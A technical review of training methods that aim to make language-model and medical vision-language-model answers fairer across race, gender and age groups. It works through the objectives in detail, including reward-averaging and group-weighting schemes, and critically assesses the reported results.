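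The method generates several candidate messages for each prompt and trains the model on the best ones. Most candidates come from models trained on a larger "teacher" model's revisions. In many cases the teacher had rewritten the messages for two groups together, with instructions to make their tone, certainty and emotional pressure comparable. A classifier scores each candidate from 0 to 1 on how well it fits its intended audience and topic. The method rejects candidates that score below 0.90 or that worsen particular kinds of bias by more than a set amount. From the rest it keeps those on the Pareto frontier, where no other candidate is at least as good on every measure and better on one, and picks a winner by a weighted score. The generator, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, first learns to imitate the winners, then goes through DPO training on pairs of a winner and a lower-scoring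 candidate.

COFFEE's λ weighs quality against the gap, so quality can fall by any amount if the gap shrinks enough. A quality floor limits how poor a training example can be. It does not guarantee the quality of the finished model, and in this study quality could still decline somewhat because the original model's average score, about 0.95, was already above the floor.

For climate messages, the main version of the method reduced the difference in formality between messages to men and to women from 0.0713 to 0.0069, while the average score for fit fell only from 0.9536 to 0.9469. The losses in quality here and in COFFEE's video game results are not comparable, even though this trade-off looks far better. ROUGE-1 compares a text with a review by the same user, whereas the classifier checks only whether a message suits its audience and topic. A message could therefore become less informative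 or less persuasive without scoring lower. Islam used no human raters. The difference in fit between demographic groups also rose from 0.0091 to 0.0178.

A stricter version accepted only candidates whose fit was at most 0.01 below that of the original message. It preserved slightly more quality, with an average fit of 0.9494, but left a larger formality difference of 0.0240.

The same method made the model less fair on vaccination by two measures. The gap between men and women in persuasive pressure, an index based on features such as commands and expressions of certainty, grew from 0.8437 before training to 0.9267 after it. The difference in formality also grew, and average fit fell slightly, from 0.9590 to 0.9503. Another version, which used the teacher's paired revisions without DPO, improved both fairness and fit on vaccination but increased the gap in persuasive pressure on climate.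 Each domain had only 100 to 120 pairs of messages for gender, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

A quality threshold also works only if some candidates can pass it. When Islam repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 2, the main version found an acceptable message for 132 of the 240 climate prompts and 77 of the 200 vaccination prompts. It left the other prompts out of training, and only 28 vaccination prompts yielded a pair for DPO. COFFEE has no such threshold and can learn from poor texts, as long as some are more detailed than others.

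## Matched prompts that differ only in race or gender

People often tell a chatbot who they are or whom they are asking about. A user might write, "I'm a black person. How do I achieve a long term savings goal?" A tester can change "black" to "white" and leave the rest of the prompt the same. The two prompts form a counterfactual pair.

In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model at Meta on pairs of prompts that differ only in race or gender. Ordinary reinforcement learning improved the model's answers overall but made them depend more on the race or gender in the prompt. The researchers then tested four objectives meant to keep the improvement without the added dependence.

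### Better answers that differ more between groups

Demir and colleagues started with Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with 4 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on 10,000 conversations that don't refer to any person, so that its answers would hardly depend on race or gender. The resulting model treated groups alike but was not very helpful.

They then trained it with GRPO for 1,000 steps, sampling 16 responses to each prompt and using a weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). The reward came from Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. All the training prompts came in pairs whose two versions should get the same answer.

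The average reward rose on held-out prompts that mention no one, but the model became less consistent on several tests. One was DiscrimEval, a benchmark of yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Across 70 scenarios, the log-odds of a "yes" differed more between groups after training than before. Three other language models judged longer answers on four criteria: whether the substance would stay the same for the other group, whether the answer assumed the same competence, whether its tone was neutral, and whether it avoided uninvited remarks about the person's group. Ordinary GRPO lowered the scores on all four. For example, the trained model wrote that helping a Black grandmother choose a Medicare plan "requires culturally competent, patient-centered support", but wrote nothing similar about a white grandmother.

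In another test, the researchers took the answers the model wrote for one group and the answers it wrote for the other, with the demographic words swapped. They compared the rewards both sets received under the first group's prompt, and did this for each group. Before reinforcement learning the two sets scored almost the same, and afterwards each group's own answers scored higher.

The paper's abstract describes this as a growing difference in response quality, but the reward model scored women's answers higher when paired with women's prompts and men's answers higher when paired with men's prompts. So the tests show that content, tone and decisions came to depend on the group, but not that one group received worse answers.

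Earlier work at OpenAI had contrasting results. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) gave chatbots the same requests from users with different first names. Across four models, harmful gender stereotyping was roughly 3 to 12 times lower after reinforcement learning than before it. The researchers also found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of GPT-4o mini's answers.

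The models' starting points probably explain much of the disagreement. OpenAI's models already produced stereotypes after ordinary supervised training, so later training could reduce them. The Meta model started with almost no group differences, so they had little room to shrink. OpenAI's comparison may also include the effects of other safeguards that developers added after supervised training. Reinforcement learning seems to move a model toward text that earns a high reward, which may be more or less biased than what the model wrote before.

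### The prompt pairs and their labels

Demir and colleagues built 2,582 pairs of prompts; 1,636 contrast black and white people, and 946 contrast women and men. Most of the prompts came from public collections of health questions and everyday requests to an assistant, and some ask about public figures. A language model, Kimi K2.5, found the person in each prompt and either swapped an existing demographic word or added a short description. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, checked that both versions sounded natural and gave each pair one of three labels.

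| Label | Pairs | Desired behaviour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Same advice, depth and tone | Cooking instructions for a black or white user |
| Dependent | 379 | Answer uses the attribute | Notable female or male film-makers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either approach is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

Another 725 prompts, such as "What is 5G?", involve no person and have no second version.

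The labels follow a written policy that the researchers developed with domain experts, but they still depend on judgments that others might dispute. For example, after one kind of training, the model answered the savings question by telling the black user about free financial workshops run by Black-led nonprofits, and told the white user nothing similar. This counts as a fault because the pair is labelled invariant, although some users might welcome the information. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are contestable and do not plan to release their evaluation rubrics or dataset splits, to avoid presenting the labels as ground truth.

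### Rewards under two different prompts

GRPO standardises rewards separately for each prompt, which removes any gap in average reward between two prompts. If three answers to the man's version of a question score 10, 8 and 6, and three answers to the woman's version score 4, 2 and 0, the advantages are 1.22, 0 and −1.22 in both cases.

Skipping the standardisation would not be enough, because the six-point gap between the two prompts could reflect an arbitrary offset rather than worse answers. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score for one prompt would not change how well the reward model fits its training data. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this holds for any amount that depends only on the prompt, and that the optimal policy under a KL penalty also stays the same.

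Comparing answers to different prompts would determine the offset. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not limit comparisons to answers to the same prompt. Its analysis also suggests that comparisons across prompts can yield more reliable labels, because answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality.

Demir and colleagues measured how much demographic words affect the Skywork model's scores. They sampled answers from the starting model, kept those that contained no demographic words to swap, and scored each one under both versions of its prompt, so only the prompt could change the score. The white version gave the higher score in 69.0 percent of the race comparisons, and the male version did so in 73.8 percent of the gender comparisons.

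| Answers written for | Score under white or male prompt minus score under black or female prompt |
|---|---|
| White person | +0.331 |
| Black person | +0.153 |
| Man | +0.379 |
| Woman | +0.088 |

These differences have two parts. Averaging the rows for each attribute gives a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts, which GRPO cancels. The rest is a bonus of about 0.09 for race and 0.15 for gender that an answer receives under the prompt it was written for. Standardisation doesn't remove this bonus, because some answers to the same prompt are more tailored than others. GRPO then makes the tailored answers more likely, which helps explain why the two versions diverge.

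Other reward models react much more strongly, and not always in the same direction. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, trained reward models on public preference data and had them score copies of the same answer that differed only in an added opening sentence. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the copy beginning "I am a woman" higher than the copy with no added sentence in 98.8 percent of cases, and higher than the copy beginning "I am a man" in about 90 percent. Adding "I am a woman" to the worse of two answers lowered the model's accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

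The training data seem to determine which group a reward model favours. Reward models trained on each of the four Reddit datasets favoured "woman" over "man" and usually "black" over "white". Those trained on a dataset of machine-written answers from Anthropic favoured answers with no prefix, and white over black. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training and similar ones after it. A developer therefore cannot assume that a reward model will favour the groups that society usually favours. The test is artificial, because chatbots rarely begin an answer with "I am a woman".

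Kumar and colleagues also made the reward model much less sensitive to the prefixes, with little loss of accuracy. They added three copies of each training comparison, with randomly chosen prefixes on the answers and the original preference unchanged. Like the constrained reward models of Choi and colleagues, this method reduces the bias before reinforcement learning can amplify it. The Meta experiment instead left the reward model unchanged and altered how training used its scores.

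### Response Matching and Reward Symmetrization

Response Matching acts on the policy's probabilities and leaves the rewards alone. For matching prompts x and x′, it adds a penalty on the difference between the next-token distributions p and p′:

L = L_GRPO + λ JSD(p, p′)

Here L_GRPO is the ordinary loss, λ is 0.1, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of p and p′ from their midpoint (p + p′)/2. The JSD is zero when the distributions p and p′ are the same.

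This penalty has a weakness: small differences at each token add up over a long answer. Suppose that at every token the model is one percentage point more likely to insert a remark about women when the prompt mentions a woman. The divergence at each token is only about 0.0035, but over 400 tokens the chance of at least one such remark is 98 percent. In three published sample pairs, the penalised divergence is between 0.005 and 0.007, but the divergence between the finished answers is between 0.23 and 0.28, about the same as in samples from a method that does not match tokens.

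Reward Symmetrization judges whole answers instead. It needs a way to move an answer from one prompt to the other, and for this Demir and colleagues use a set of word-swapping rules, τ. The rules exchange "she" and "he", "mother" and "father", or "black" and "white", and leave quotations and phrases such as "Black Friday" unchanged. The reward for an answer y to prompt x becomes

r_pair(y) = ½ [ r(x, y) + r(x′, τ(y)) ]

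and GRPO standardises it as usual. An answer that scores well only under its own prompt loses part of its advantage. If a savings guide for a black user recommends "Black-led" institutions, for example, the swapped version recommends "White-led" institutions to a white user, which presumably scores poorly.

Averaging does not penalise inconsistency itself. An answer that scores 10 under its own prompt and 2 under the other averages 6, so it still beats one that scores 5 under both. Averaging also does not discourage remarks that score well for either group. In one printed example, a man and a woman asked about fixed-rate and variable-rate mortgages. The model explained both types to each of them, but it told only the woman that women often prefer fixed rates. The method never compares the man's answers with the woman's, so it cannot detect remarks that appear in only one set.

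### Reward Expectation Matching

Reward Expectation Matching does compare the two sets. Let μ be the average reward of the model's answers to x, and μ′ the average reward of its answers to x′. The method adds the loss

L = ½ (μ − μ′)²

The chain rule gives its gradient:

∇L = (μ − μ′) ∇μ − (μ − μ′) ∇μ′

The identity behind REINFORCE gives ∇μ = E[ r(x, y) ∇log π(y | x) ], so the gradient weights each answer to x by its reward times the gap. Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers μ and raises μ′ when μ is larger than μ′.

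The true gap is unknown, so the method estimates it from the sampled answers. If it used all n answers to x, each answer would influence the gap that multiplies its own reward, and an unusually high reward would count twice. To avoid this bias, the method uses a leave-one-out mean for answer i, m₋ᵢ, which is the average reward of the other n − 1 answers. This mean does not depend on answer i, so the estimated gradient is correct on average. The method also subtracts m₋ᵢ from answer i's reward as a baseline.

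With z for the standardised reward and m and m′ for the full averages, the final weights for answers to x and x′ are

Aᵢ = zᵢ − λ (m₋ᵢ − m′)(rᵢ − m₋ᵢ)

A′ᵢ = z′ᵢ + λ (m − m′₋ᵢ)(r′ᵢ − m′₋ᵢ)

where λ, which the paper calls α, is again 0.1. The correction survives because the method adds it after the standardisation.

Suppose the model gives three answers to each prompt, and the answers to x score 9, 7 and 5 while those to x′ score 6, 4 and 2. For the answer that scores 9, the leave-one-out mean is 6, the average of the other two answers to x. The answers to x′ average 4, so the estimated gap is 6 − 4 = 2. The answer scores 3 points above its leave-one-out mean, so its correction is −0.1 × 2 × 3 = −0.60.

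| Prompt | Reward | Standardised reward | Correction | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 9 | +1.22 | −0.60 | +0.62 |
| x | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 5 | −1.22 | +1.20 | −0.02 |
| x′ | 6 | +1.22 | +1.20 | +2.42 |
| x′ | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| x′ | 2 | −1.22 | −0.60 | −1.82 |

With the correction, the model still learns to prefer the best answer to x, but much more slowly, and it learns to prefer the best answer to x′ faster. In effect, the correction lowers the learning rate for the better-served prompt, x, and raises it for x′.

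A large enough gap turns slower learning into levelling down, where training makes good answers to the better-served prompt less likely. At 16 answers per prompt and λ = 0.1, this happens once the gap multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards exceeds about 9.4, because the correction then outweighs the ordinary reward. In the example, the standard deviation is 1.63, so the limit would be a gap of 5.7. The correction shrinks as the gap closes, whereas COFFEE's rewards stayed the same size for any gap.

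This objective compares raw scores from two prompts, so any arbitrary offset between them becomes part of the gap. If both groups received identical answers, the Skywork model's scores would still differ by about 0.24 on average, in favour of white and male prompts, and training would begin to make the answers differ. With the spread in the example, a gap this small would slow learning for the favoured prompt by only about 4 percent. Offsets on individual prompts may be larger.

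### Comparing both answers under the same prompt

Transformed Reward Expectation Matching removes the offset by scoring both sets of answers under the same prompt. It asks whether the answers to x score higher under x than the swapped answers to x′ do, and makes the same comparison under x′:

L = ½ ( E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))] )² + ½ ( E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))] )²

A constant specific to one prompt appears on both sides of a comparison, so it cancels. Both gaps are zero if the model gives the two groups the same answers apart from the swapped words.

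Each answer now has two rewards, one under its own prompt and one under the other prompt after swapping. Let d be the gap under x, d′ the gap under x′, and c and c′ the amounts by which the answer's two rewards exceed their leave-one-out means. For an answer to x, the final weight is

Aᵢ = zᵢ − λ d c + λ d′ c′

This formula affects quality less than the plain version does. Suppose both gaps are 2. A generally good answer that scores one point above average under both prompts has a correction of −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. A tailored answer that gains a point under its own prompt and loses a point under the other has a correction of −0.2 − 0.2 = −0.4. The objective therefore discourages tailoring without affecting general quality when the gaps are equal. If the gaps differ, the terms no longer cancel exactly, and general quality is affected too.

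The word-swapping rules limit what this comparison can detect. They do not change names or stereotypes that contain no demographic word, and they also swap words that refer to other people in the answer. Demir and colleagues considered using a language model for the swap, but it would have to run on every sampled answer and might introduce other demographic changes.

### Results for the four objectives

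The researchers mostly plot their results as curves over training. The next table summarises how they describe the models trained only on invariant pairs.

| Method | Group difference on DiscrimEval | Longer answers | Typical remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | Largest | Lowest scores on all four criteria | Stereotypes, commentary, changed advice and tone |
| Response Matching | Smaller | Far weaker than its benchmark results suggest | Short demographic phrases inserted into similar answers |
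| Reward Symmetrization | Smaller | Fewer stereotypes and differences in substance | Whole paragraphs of demographic commentary |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Smaller, but far above the starting model | Better than ordinary GRPO | Identity or diversity framing for one group, changed advice |
| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Smaller | Highest scores | Mostly uninvited commentary or disclaimers |

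All the methods reached a similar reward on held-out prompts, but none kept the model as consistent as it was before reinforcement learning. With the transformed objective, a group's own answers still scored 0.41 to 0.97 higher than answers swapped in from the other group. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to choosing the group's own answer 60 to 73 percent of the time. The difference was smaller than under ordinary GRPO for every objective and all four groups, and smallest for the two methods that swap answers between prompts.

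Demir and colleagues tried fairness weights of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2 with the transformed objective. The highest weight reduced the DiscrimEval difference further, but it also lowered the held-out reward, the judges' scores and accuracy on questions that require equal treatment. They chose 0.1 because it gave the highest judge score, and used the same weight for the untransformed version without a separate search. The comparison may therefore slightly favor the transformed objective.

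Fixed-choice benchmarks were misleading. On BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question lacks the information to answer it, even ordinary GRPO reduced bias below the starting level. Response Matching did well on fixed-choice tests because it stabilises the probability of a single token. A developer who used only such tests could have picked a model that treats people very differently in full answers.

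The figure reported for DiscrimEval can also hide differences because it averages over scenarios. If a model favours women in one decision and men in another, the two differences can cancel out.

### Prompts where race or gender should matter

A model can pass most tests of equal treatment by ignoring demographic words. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and found that 32 rewarded treating every group the same. But some questions have different correct answers for different groups. The US military draft applies only to men, and an employer that bans headwear may have to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap. When the researchers told large models to avoid bias, the models got worse at recognising such differences in nearly every test.

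The Difference Awareness benchmark asks multiple-choice questions whose options are one group, the other group, or neither. Demir and colleagues used 1,819 of the questions, of which 1,121 require the model to recognise a difference and 698 require equal treatment. They report accuracy on the equal-treatment questions as equivalent to the benchmark's measure of contextual awareness, but that measure is the share of a model's "these groups differ" answers that are correct. A model that always answered "neither" would have perfect accuracy on the equal-treatment questions without understanding when groups differ. Accuracy on both kinds of question is therefore needed to tell whether a model has become fairer or just recognises fewer differences.

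To test this, the researchers trained new models on a mixture of invariant, dependent and person-free prompts. They applied a fairness objective only to the invariant pairs and used the ordinary reward for the rest. They tested Reward Symmetrization and the transformed objective this way, but not Response Matching or plain Reward Expectation Matching.

| Test after mixed training | Ordinary GRPO | Reward Symmetrization | Transformed objective |
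|---|---|---|---|
| Questions requiring equal treatment | Accuracy falls | Accuracy falls | Keeps its early accuracy |
| Questions requiring a difference | Accuracy rises | Accuracy rises | Below both others |
| Judge score on dependent prompts | Falls | Close to the starting model | Close to the starting model |
| Judge score on agnostic prompts | Lower | Higher | Higher |
| Group difference on DiscrimEval | Grows | Grows to the same level | Grows to the same level |

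On the multiple-choice questions, the transformed objective did better where "neither" was correct and worse where "neither" was wrong, as one would expect if training had made the model more inclined to answer "neither" in general. However, the smallest fairness weight gave the lowest accuracy on the questions where "neither" was wrong, so accuracy on them did not simply fall as the weight increased.

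In the longer answers to dependent prompts, the judges looked for specific advice that used the person's race or gender. The models trained with a fairness objective gave such advice about as often as the model trained with ordinary GRPO, and they scored higher on tone and judgment. Selective training may therefore preserve useful adaptation in open-ended answers while still causing some loss in short factual choices.

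The DiscrimEval result is harder to reconcile with the paper's main claim. When the training data included prompts where demographics mattered, neither fairness objective reduced the final difference between groups in yes-or-no decisions. The earlier reduction may depend on training only on pairs that deserve equal treatment, which is not how developers train general chatbots.

### Whose answers changed, and whether quality held

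Plain Reward Expectation Matching can close a gap between groups by improving the worse-served group's answers or by making the better-served group's answers worse. The transformed objective mainly discourages tailoring answers to the group, so each group loses some text that the reward model scores highly for that group's prompt.

Whether that is a loss depends on the text. When prompted about a typical female chef's training, the model trained with ordinary GRPO generated the claim that women chefs excel at plant-based cuisine. With the transformed objective, it generated a description of formal and practical routes into the profession for both sexes. Most readers would probably prefer the second answer, even if the first received a bonus from the reward model. Losing a reference to a useful local service for Black seniors would be more serious, provided the service existed.

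The evidence that overall quality held steady is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. Demir and colleagues measured quality with the Skywork reward model, which had also supplied the training reward, on 725 prompts that mention no person. A fairness objective is least likely to change the answers to such prompts, and testing on them cannot reveal a drop in quality for men, women, or black or white users.

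For the invariant pairs, each of the three outside judges saw one answer and imagined how it would read if the person belonged to the other group. This did not measure general quality, so a vague answer could receive full marks if it would be equally vague for everyone. Two answers could also differ in depth without either showing an obvious sign of bias. The judges' agreement beyond chance was only fair (weighted kappa between 0.26 and 0.39), although averaging over many answers reduces the noise.

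On dependent prompts, the judges lowered the score for generic or evasive answers, which offers some protection against rewarding bland ones. But the starting model, which the researchers call unhelpful, scored about as well on these prompts as the models trained with a fairness objective. The dependent score therefore doesn't appear to measure the helpfulness that reinforcement learning added.

The printed answers also contain factual errors, despite high rewards. Asked about Disneyland rides for a ten-year-old boy, a model trained with Response Matching listed Space Mountain twice, in two different parts of the park, and recommended Test Track, which is in Florida. Several answers cite surveys and percentages without a traceable source. Measuring any loss of quality from equal treatment would require independent ratings of accuracy and usefulness, reported separately for each version of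 the prompt.

### Differences that equal averages leave in place

Like COFFEE's gap penalty, both versions of Reward Expectation Matching compare only averages. One group might receive career advice that stresses technical skills and the other advice that stresses creativity, yet both groups' answers could have an average reward of 8. Scoring the answers under the same prompt makes such a difference easier to detect, but only if the reward model scores the two kinds of advice differently. Even then, gains from one kind of tailoring can offset losses from another in the average.

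A developer could match the whole distribution of answers instead of an average. In *MaD-RL*, Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on the Meta experiment, train a model so that chosen categories appear in its outputs in specified proportions. For matched prompts, the categories might be types of career advice, with the same target proportions for women and men. The developer would have to name the categories in advance, and the answers could still differ between women and men in ways the categories don't cover.

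Results for explicit words such as "black" and "female" may not extend to subtler signs of identity. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared cues such as explicit labels, names, dialect and earlier conversation in nine combinations of task and model. The direction of bias found with a single cue differed from the direction found with most cues in 32.4 percent of cases for race and 22.6 percent for gender. For race, dialect differed from the majority in six of the nine comparisons. A model trained on the Meta pairs could learn to give the same answer whatever race people state and still respond differently depending on their dialect.

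The words "black" and "white" are a further difficulty because they also name colours. In *Aligned but Blind* (2025), alignment training made a model reject openly racist statements but raised its tendency to link "black" with negative words from 64.1 to 91.4 percent, where 50 percent would be unbiased. When the prompts used racial names instead, the figure was 38.5 percent. The aligned model behaved as though the ambiguous words referred only to colours, so it did not apply what it had learned about race. Training on pairs that signal race with these words could have a similar result if the model learns to ignore the words rather than to treat people equally.

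## Giving more weight to the groups a model serves worst

Instead of penalising the gap between groups, a developer can leave the rewards alone and change how much each group counts in the update. If J_g is the average reward of the responses written for group g, training then raises

J = Σ w_g J_g

with larger weights w_g for the groups the model serves worst. As long as no weight is negative, making any group's responses worse cannot raise J, so this objective, unlike a gap penalty, never rewards levelling down.

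### The worst-group objective

The most extreme weighting gives everything to the group with the lowest average. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed this for people whose preferences differ. They train a separate reward model r_g for each group and look for the policy that maximises

min over g of ( E[ r_g(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) )

This is still a form of weighting. *MPO* (2025) points out that choosing the weights that minimise a weighted sum of the groups' rewards gives the same objective.

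Chakraborty and colleagues use several reward models because a single one, trained on everybody's comparisons, learns an average in which each group counts by its share of the data. They prove that the resulting error for a group increases as its preferences become more unusual and its share gets smaller. They also trained GPT-2 on film reviews, with a majority who wanted positive reviews and a minority who wanted short ones. With one reward model, the reviews became very positive but no more concise.

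However, a separate reward model needs enough data from its group. In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated the film-review experiment with minorities of different sizes. The worst-group method brought the minority's scores near the majority's only when the minority made up about 20 percent of the population. For smaller groups, the method gives extra weight to preferences it has estimated poorly. They reduce this problem by training one layer of the reward model on everyone's comparisons and only a small final part on each group's own.

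### How EQPO weights patients

This difficulty doesn't arise in medical diagnosis, because each case has a recorded answer. In *EQPO*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2025) trained vision-language models that take a medical image, write out their reasoning and name a diagnosis. The reward is 1 if the diagnosis is correct and 0 if not, regardless of the reasoning.

Under ordinary GRPO, a group with 400 patients has roughly 16 times the influence of a group with 25. EQPO (Equitable Group Relative Policy Optimization) reduces this imbalance. It samples ten answers for each image and standardises their rewards as GRPO does, which gives each answer a value z. It then sorts the images by dataset and, within each dataset, by the patient's age or sex. If these labels are missing, a clustering algorithm called K-means groups images whose ten rewards look alike. For each group γ, the method computes

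T_γ = √N_γ × r̄_γ

where N_γ is the number of images in the group and r̄_γ is their mean reward. The same formula gives a factor T_d for the whole dataset. An answer's advantage is then

A = z / ( T_d T_γ σ )

where σ is the standard deviation of z / (T_d T_γ) over the batch and restores the usual overall size. A small lower limit on T_d T_γ prevents division by zero. Answers count for more when their group is small or the model often gets it wrong.

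Suppose a batch contains 25 older and 400 younger patients from one dataset. The model gives ten answers for each patient, and gets four right for each older patient and eight for each younger one. T_γ is √25 × 0.4 = 2 for the older group and √400 × 0.8 = 16 for the younger. T_d is the same for both groups, so it cancels.

| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO advantage, correct answer | +1.22 | +0.50 |
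| GRPO advantage, wrong answer | −0.82 | −2.00 |
| EQPO advantage, correct answer | +4.52 | +0.23 |
| EQPO advantage, wrong answer | −3.01 | −0.92 |
| Share of total weight, GRPO | 5.9% | 94.1% |
| Share of total weight, EQPO | 33.3% | 66.7% |

The weight of each older patient relative to a younger one is eight times what it is under GRPO. The older group's smaller size contributes a factor of four, and its lower accuracy contributes a factor of two. Every advantage keeps its sign, so training still makes correct answers for younger patients more likely, but more slowly.

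The formula has two weaknesses. First, it gives extra weight to small groups even if the model already serves them well. With the numbers above, a younger patient would count as much as an older one only if the model were four times as accurate for the older group. Second, it cannot help where the model fails completely. If all ten answers are wrong, every z is zero and weighting has no effect. EQPO therefore learns nothing from such cases, the same fault that Dai and colleagues criticise in GRPO.

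They also argue theoretically that this weighting leaves the groups closer in accuracy. If one group is 100 times as large as another and both start with the same accuracy, the smaller group's share of the weight rises from 1/101 to 1/11, about 9.2 times as much. The proof assumes that a group improves in proportion to its weight. The part about the final model also relies on a KL penalty, which the researchers switched off in their experiments.

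### Fairness gaps and diagnostic performance

The experiments used seven public datasets with about 280,000 records in total: chest X-rays, CT scans of the head, mammograms, lung ultrasound and three collections of skin images. They range in size from 362 ultrasound recordings to 212,000 X-ray records. Dai and colleagues trained three models on all seven datasets together and compared EQPO with GRPO, with two related algorithms, and with two fairness methods added to GRPO. One fairness method resamples the training data, and the other, Group DRO, is a worst-group method originally designed for classifiers.

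The main measure of quality is F1, which combines the share of a condition's cases that the model finds with the share of its positive diagnoses that are correct. The researchers average it over conditions, groups and datasets. The F1 gap is the difference in F1 between the best-served and worst-served groups. The table also shows, in percentage points, the largest difference between groups in the share of cases found and in the share of positive diagnoses that are wrong.

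| Model and method | F1 gap | Gap in cases found | Gap in wrong positives | Average F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QoQ-Med3-8B, GRPO | 0.0918 | 10.38 | 16.63 | 0.3008 | 76.62% |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO | 0.0526 | 5.49 | 22.66 | 0.3020 | 78.66% |
| QoQ-Med3-8B, EQPO without labels | 0.0715 | 5.70 | 30.59 | 0.2944 | 79.20% |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO | 0.0795 | 6.48 | 22.42 | 0.3123 | 80.02% |
| MedGemma-4B, GRPO with Group DRO | 0.0871 | 7.37 | 16.04 | 0.3271 | 81.19% |
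| MedGemma-4B, EQPO | 0.0721 | 6.66 | 11.67 | 0.3218 | 81.83% |
| MedGemma-4B, EQPO without labels | 0.1067 | 11.56 | 25.15 | 0.3513 | 79.23% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, GRPO | 0.0973 | 9.09 | 11.39 | 0.2550 | 80.45% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B, EQPO | 0.0452 | 5.55 | 16.80 | 0.2647 | 80.75% |

With demographic labels, EQPO narrowed the F1 gap by 43 percent on QoQ-Med3, 9 percent on MedGemma and 54 percent on Qwen. Average F1 rose slightly on all three models, but the gap in false positives widened on two of them. The abstract reports a 27.2 percent narrower gap in false positives and a 12.5 percent higher F1 on MedGemma, but the narrower gap comes from the version with labels and the higher F1 from the version without them. The version without labels also had wider gaps than ordinary GRPO on all three measures in the table.

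Some of the differences are within the variation between training runs. In a separate table of means and standard deviations over four runs, MedGemma's F1 gap is 0.0753 ± 0.0059 with GRPO and 0.0724 ± 0.0004 with EQPO. Qwen's gap fell more, from 0.0821 ± 0.0215 with GRPO to 0.0522 ± 0.0099 with EQPO. The table leaves out QoQ-Med3, the source of the paper's best-known figure. Its averages also differ from the main results, which supposedly cover four runs too. For example, EQPO's accuracy on MedGemma is 80.40 percent in this table but 81.83 percent in the main results.

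These figures show very little about whether the reasoning is fluent, clear or true, because the evaluation scores only the diagnosis extracted from each response. Dai and colleagues print two cases in which EQPO's explanation is better than GRPO's. They also ran a short trial of 50 training steps in which a language model's rating of the reasoning was part of the reward. EQPO beat GRPO with resampling on 10 of 11 measures in that trial, but all 11 assessed the diagnosis, and the researchers do not report the ratings of the reasoning.

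### Which patients gained

Dai and colleagues report that F1 rose for 25 of 33 patient groups on MedGemma, which would mean that small groups gained with little loss for the others. But their detailed results for the same two methods show 18 gains, 14 losses and one tie. The next table uses the detailed results, along with average F1 over repeated runs.

| Images | Groups that gained | Average F1, GRPO | Average F1, EQPO |
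|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 6 of 6 | 0.267 | 0.322 |
| Skin images (PAD-UFES-20) | 5 of 6 | 0.243 | 0.362 |
| Head CT scans | 4 of 5 | 0.637 | 0.695 |
| Skin images (ISIC-2020) | 3 of 6 | 0.513 | 0.496 |
| Skin images (HAM10000) | 0 of 6 | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| Mammograms | 0 of 4 | 0.219 | 0.161 |

The averages fit the count of 18 better than the count of 25, since the latter has two of the four mammogram groups gaining.

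Results on chest X-rays improved for every group, including both men and women. Results on mammograms and HAM10000 got worse for every group, including the oldest patients, whom the method was supposed to help. The method therefore mostly shifted performance between kinds of image, not between majority and minority patients.

The mammogram results suggest that the model went wrong by giving every patient the same one of five possible categories. In every age group where all five occurred, its average true positive rate and false positive rate were both exactly 0.200. A model that always chose the same category would produce these figures, because both rates would be 1 for that category and 0 for the other four. Accuracy still rose from 83.8 to 86.8 percent because one category is much more common than the others.

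On ISIC-2020, where the model classifies lesions as malignant or benign, both rates were 0.500 in every group and accuracy was 98.2 percent. A model that calls every lesion benign would get the same figures. The gap between groups in the share of cases found fell from 1.53 points to zero, but the model apparently found no cancer in anyone. This is levelling down, although nothing in EQPO's reward favours it.

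Other methods besides EQPO had this problem. Resampling had it on ISIC-2020 with MedGemma, and ordinary GRPO had it on both datasets with Qwen. Reweighting doesn't prevent the collapse and cannot easily reverse it. When all ten answers to an image agree, their advantages are zero, so the model gets no signal from that image to try another answer.

### Clusters and other design choices

The version without labels depends on clusters that match demographic groups only loosely. Their agreement with the true groups was 0.109 on an index where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match. A weak match is unsurprising because the clustering uses only which answers were right. It therefore finds hard cases, which may be hard because of the scanner or the hospital, as Dai and colleagues acknowledge.

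The clusters did separate some patients by age. In the mammogram data, patients over 75 made up 33 percent of one cluster and 3 percent of the other. The first cluster had an average weight of 0.936 and the second only 0.001, so the model learned almost nothing from most patients. In this run on QoQ-Med3, women aged 18 to 25 received the largest average weight of any demographic group, 3.02. They probably did not need it, since ordinary GRPO on MedGemma already gave the youngest patients the highest F1 of any age group in five of the six datasets.

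The researchers varied parts of the method on QoQ-Med3:

| Variant | F1 gap | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.0918 | 0.3008 |
| Weighting by dataset only | 0.0924 | 0.2704 |
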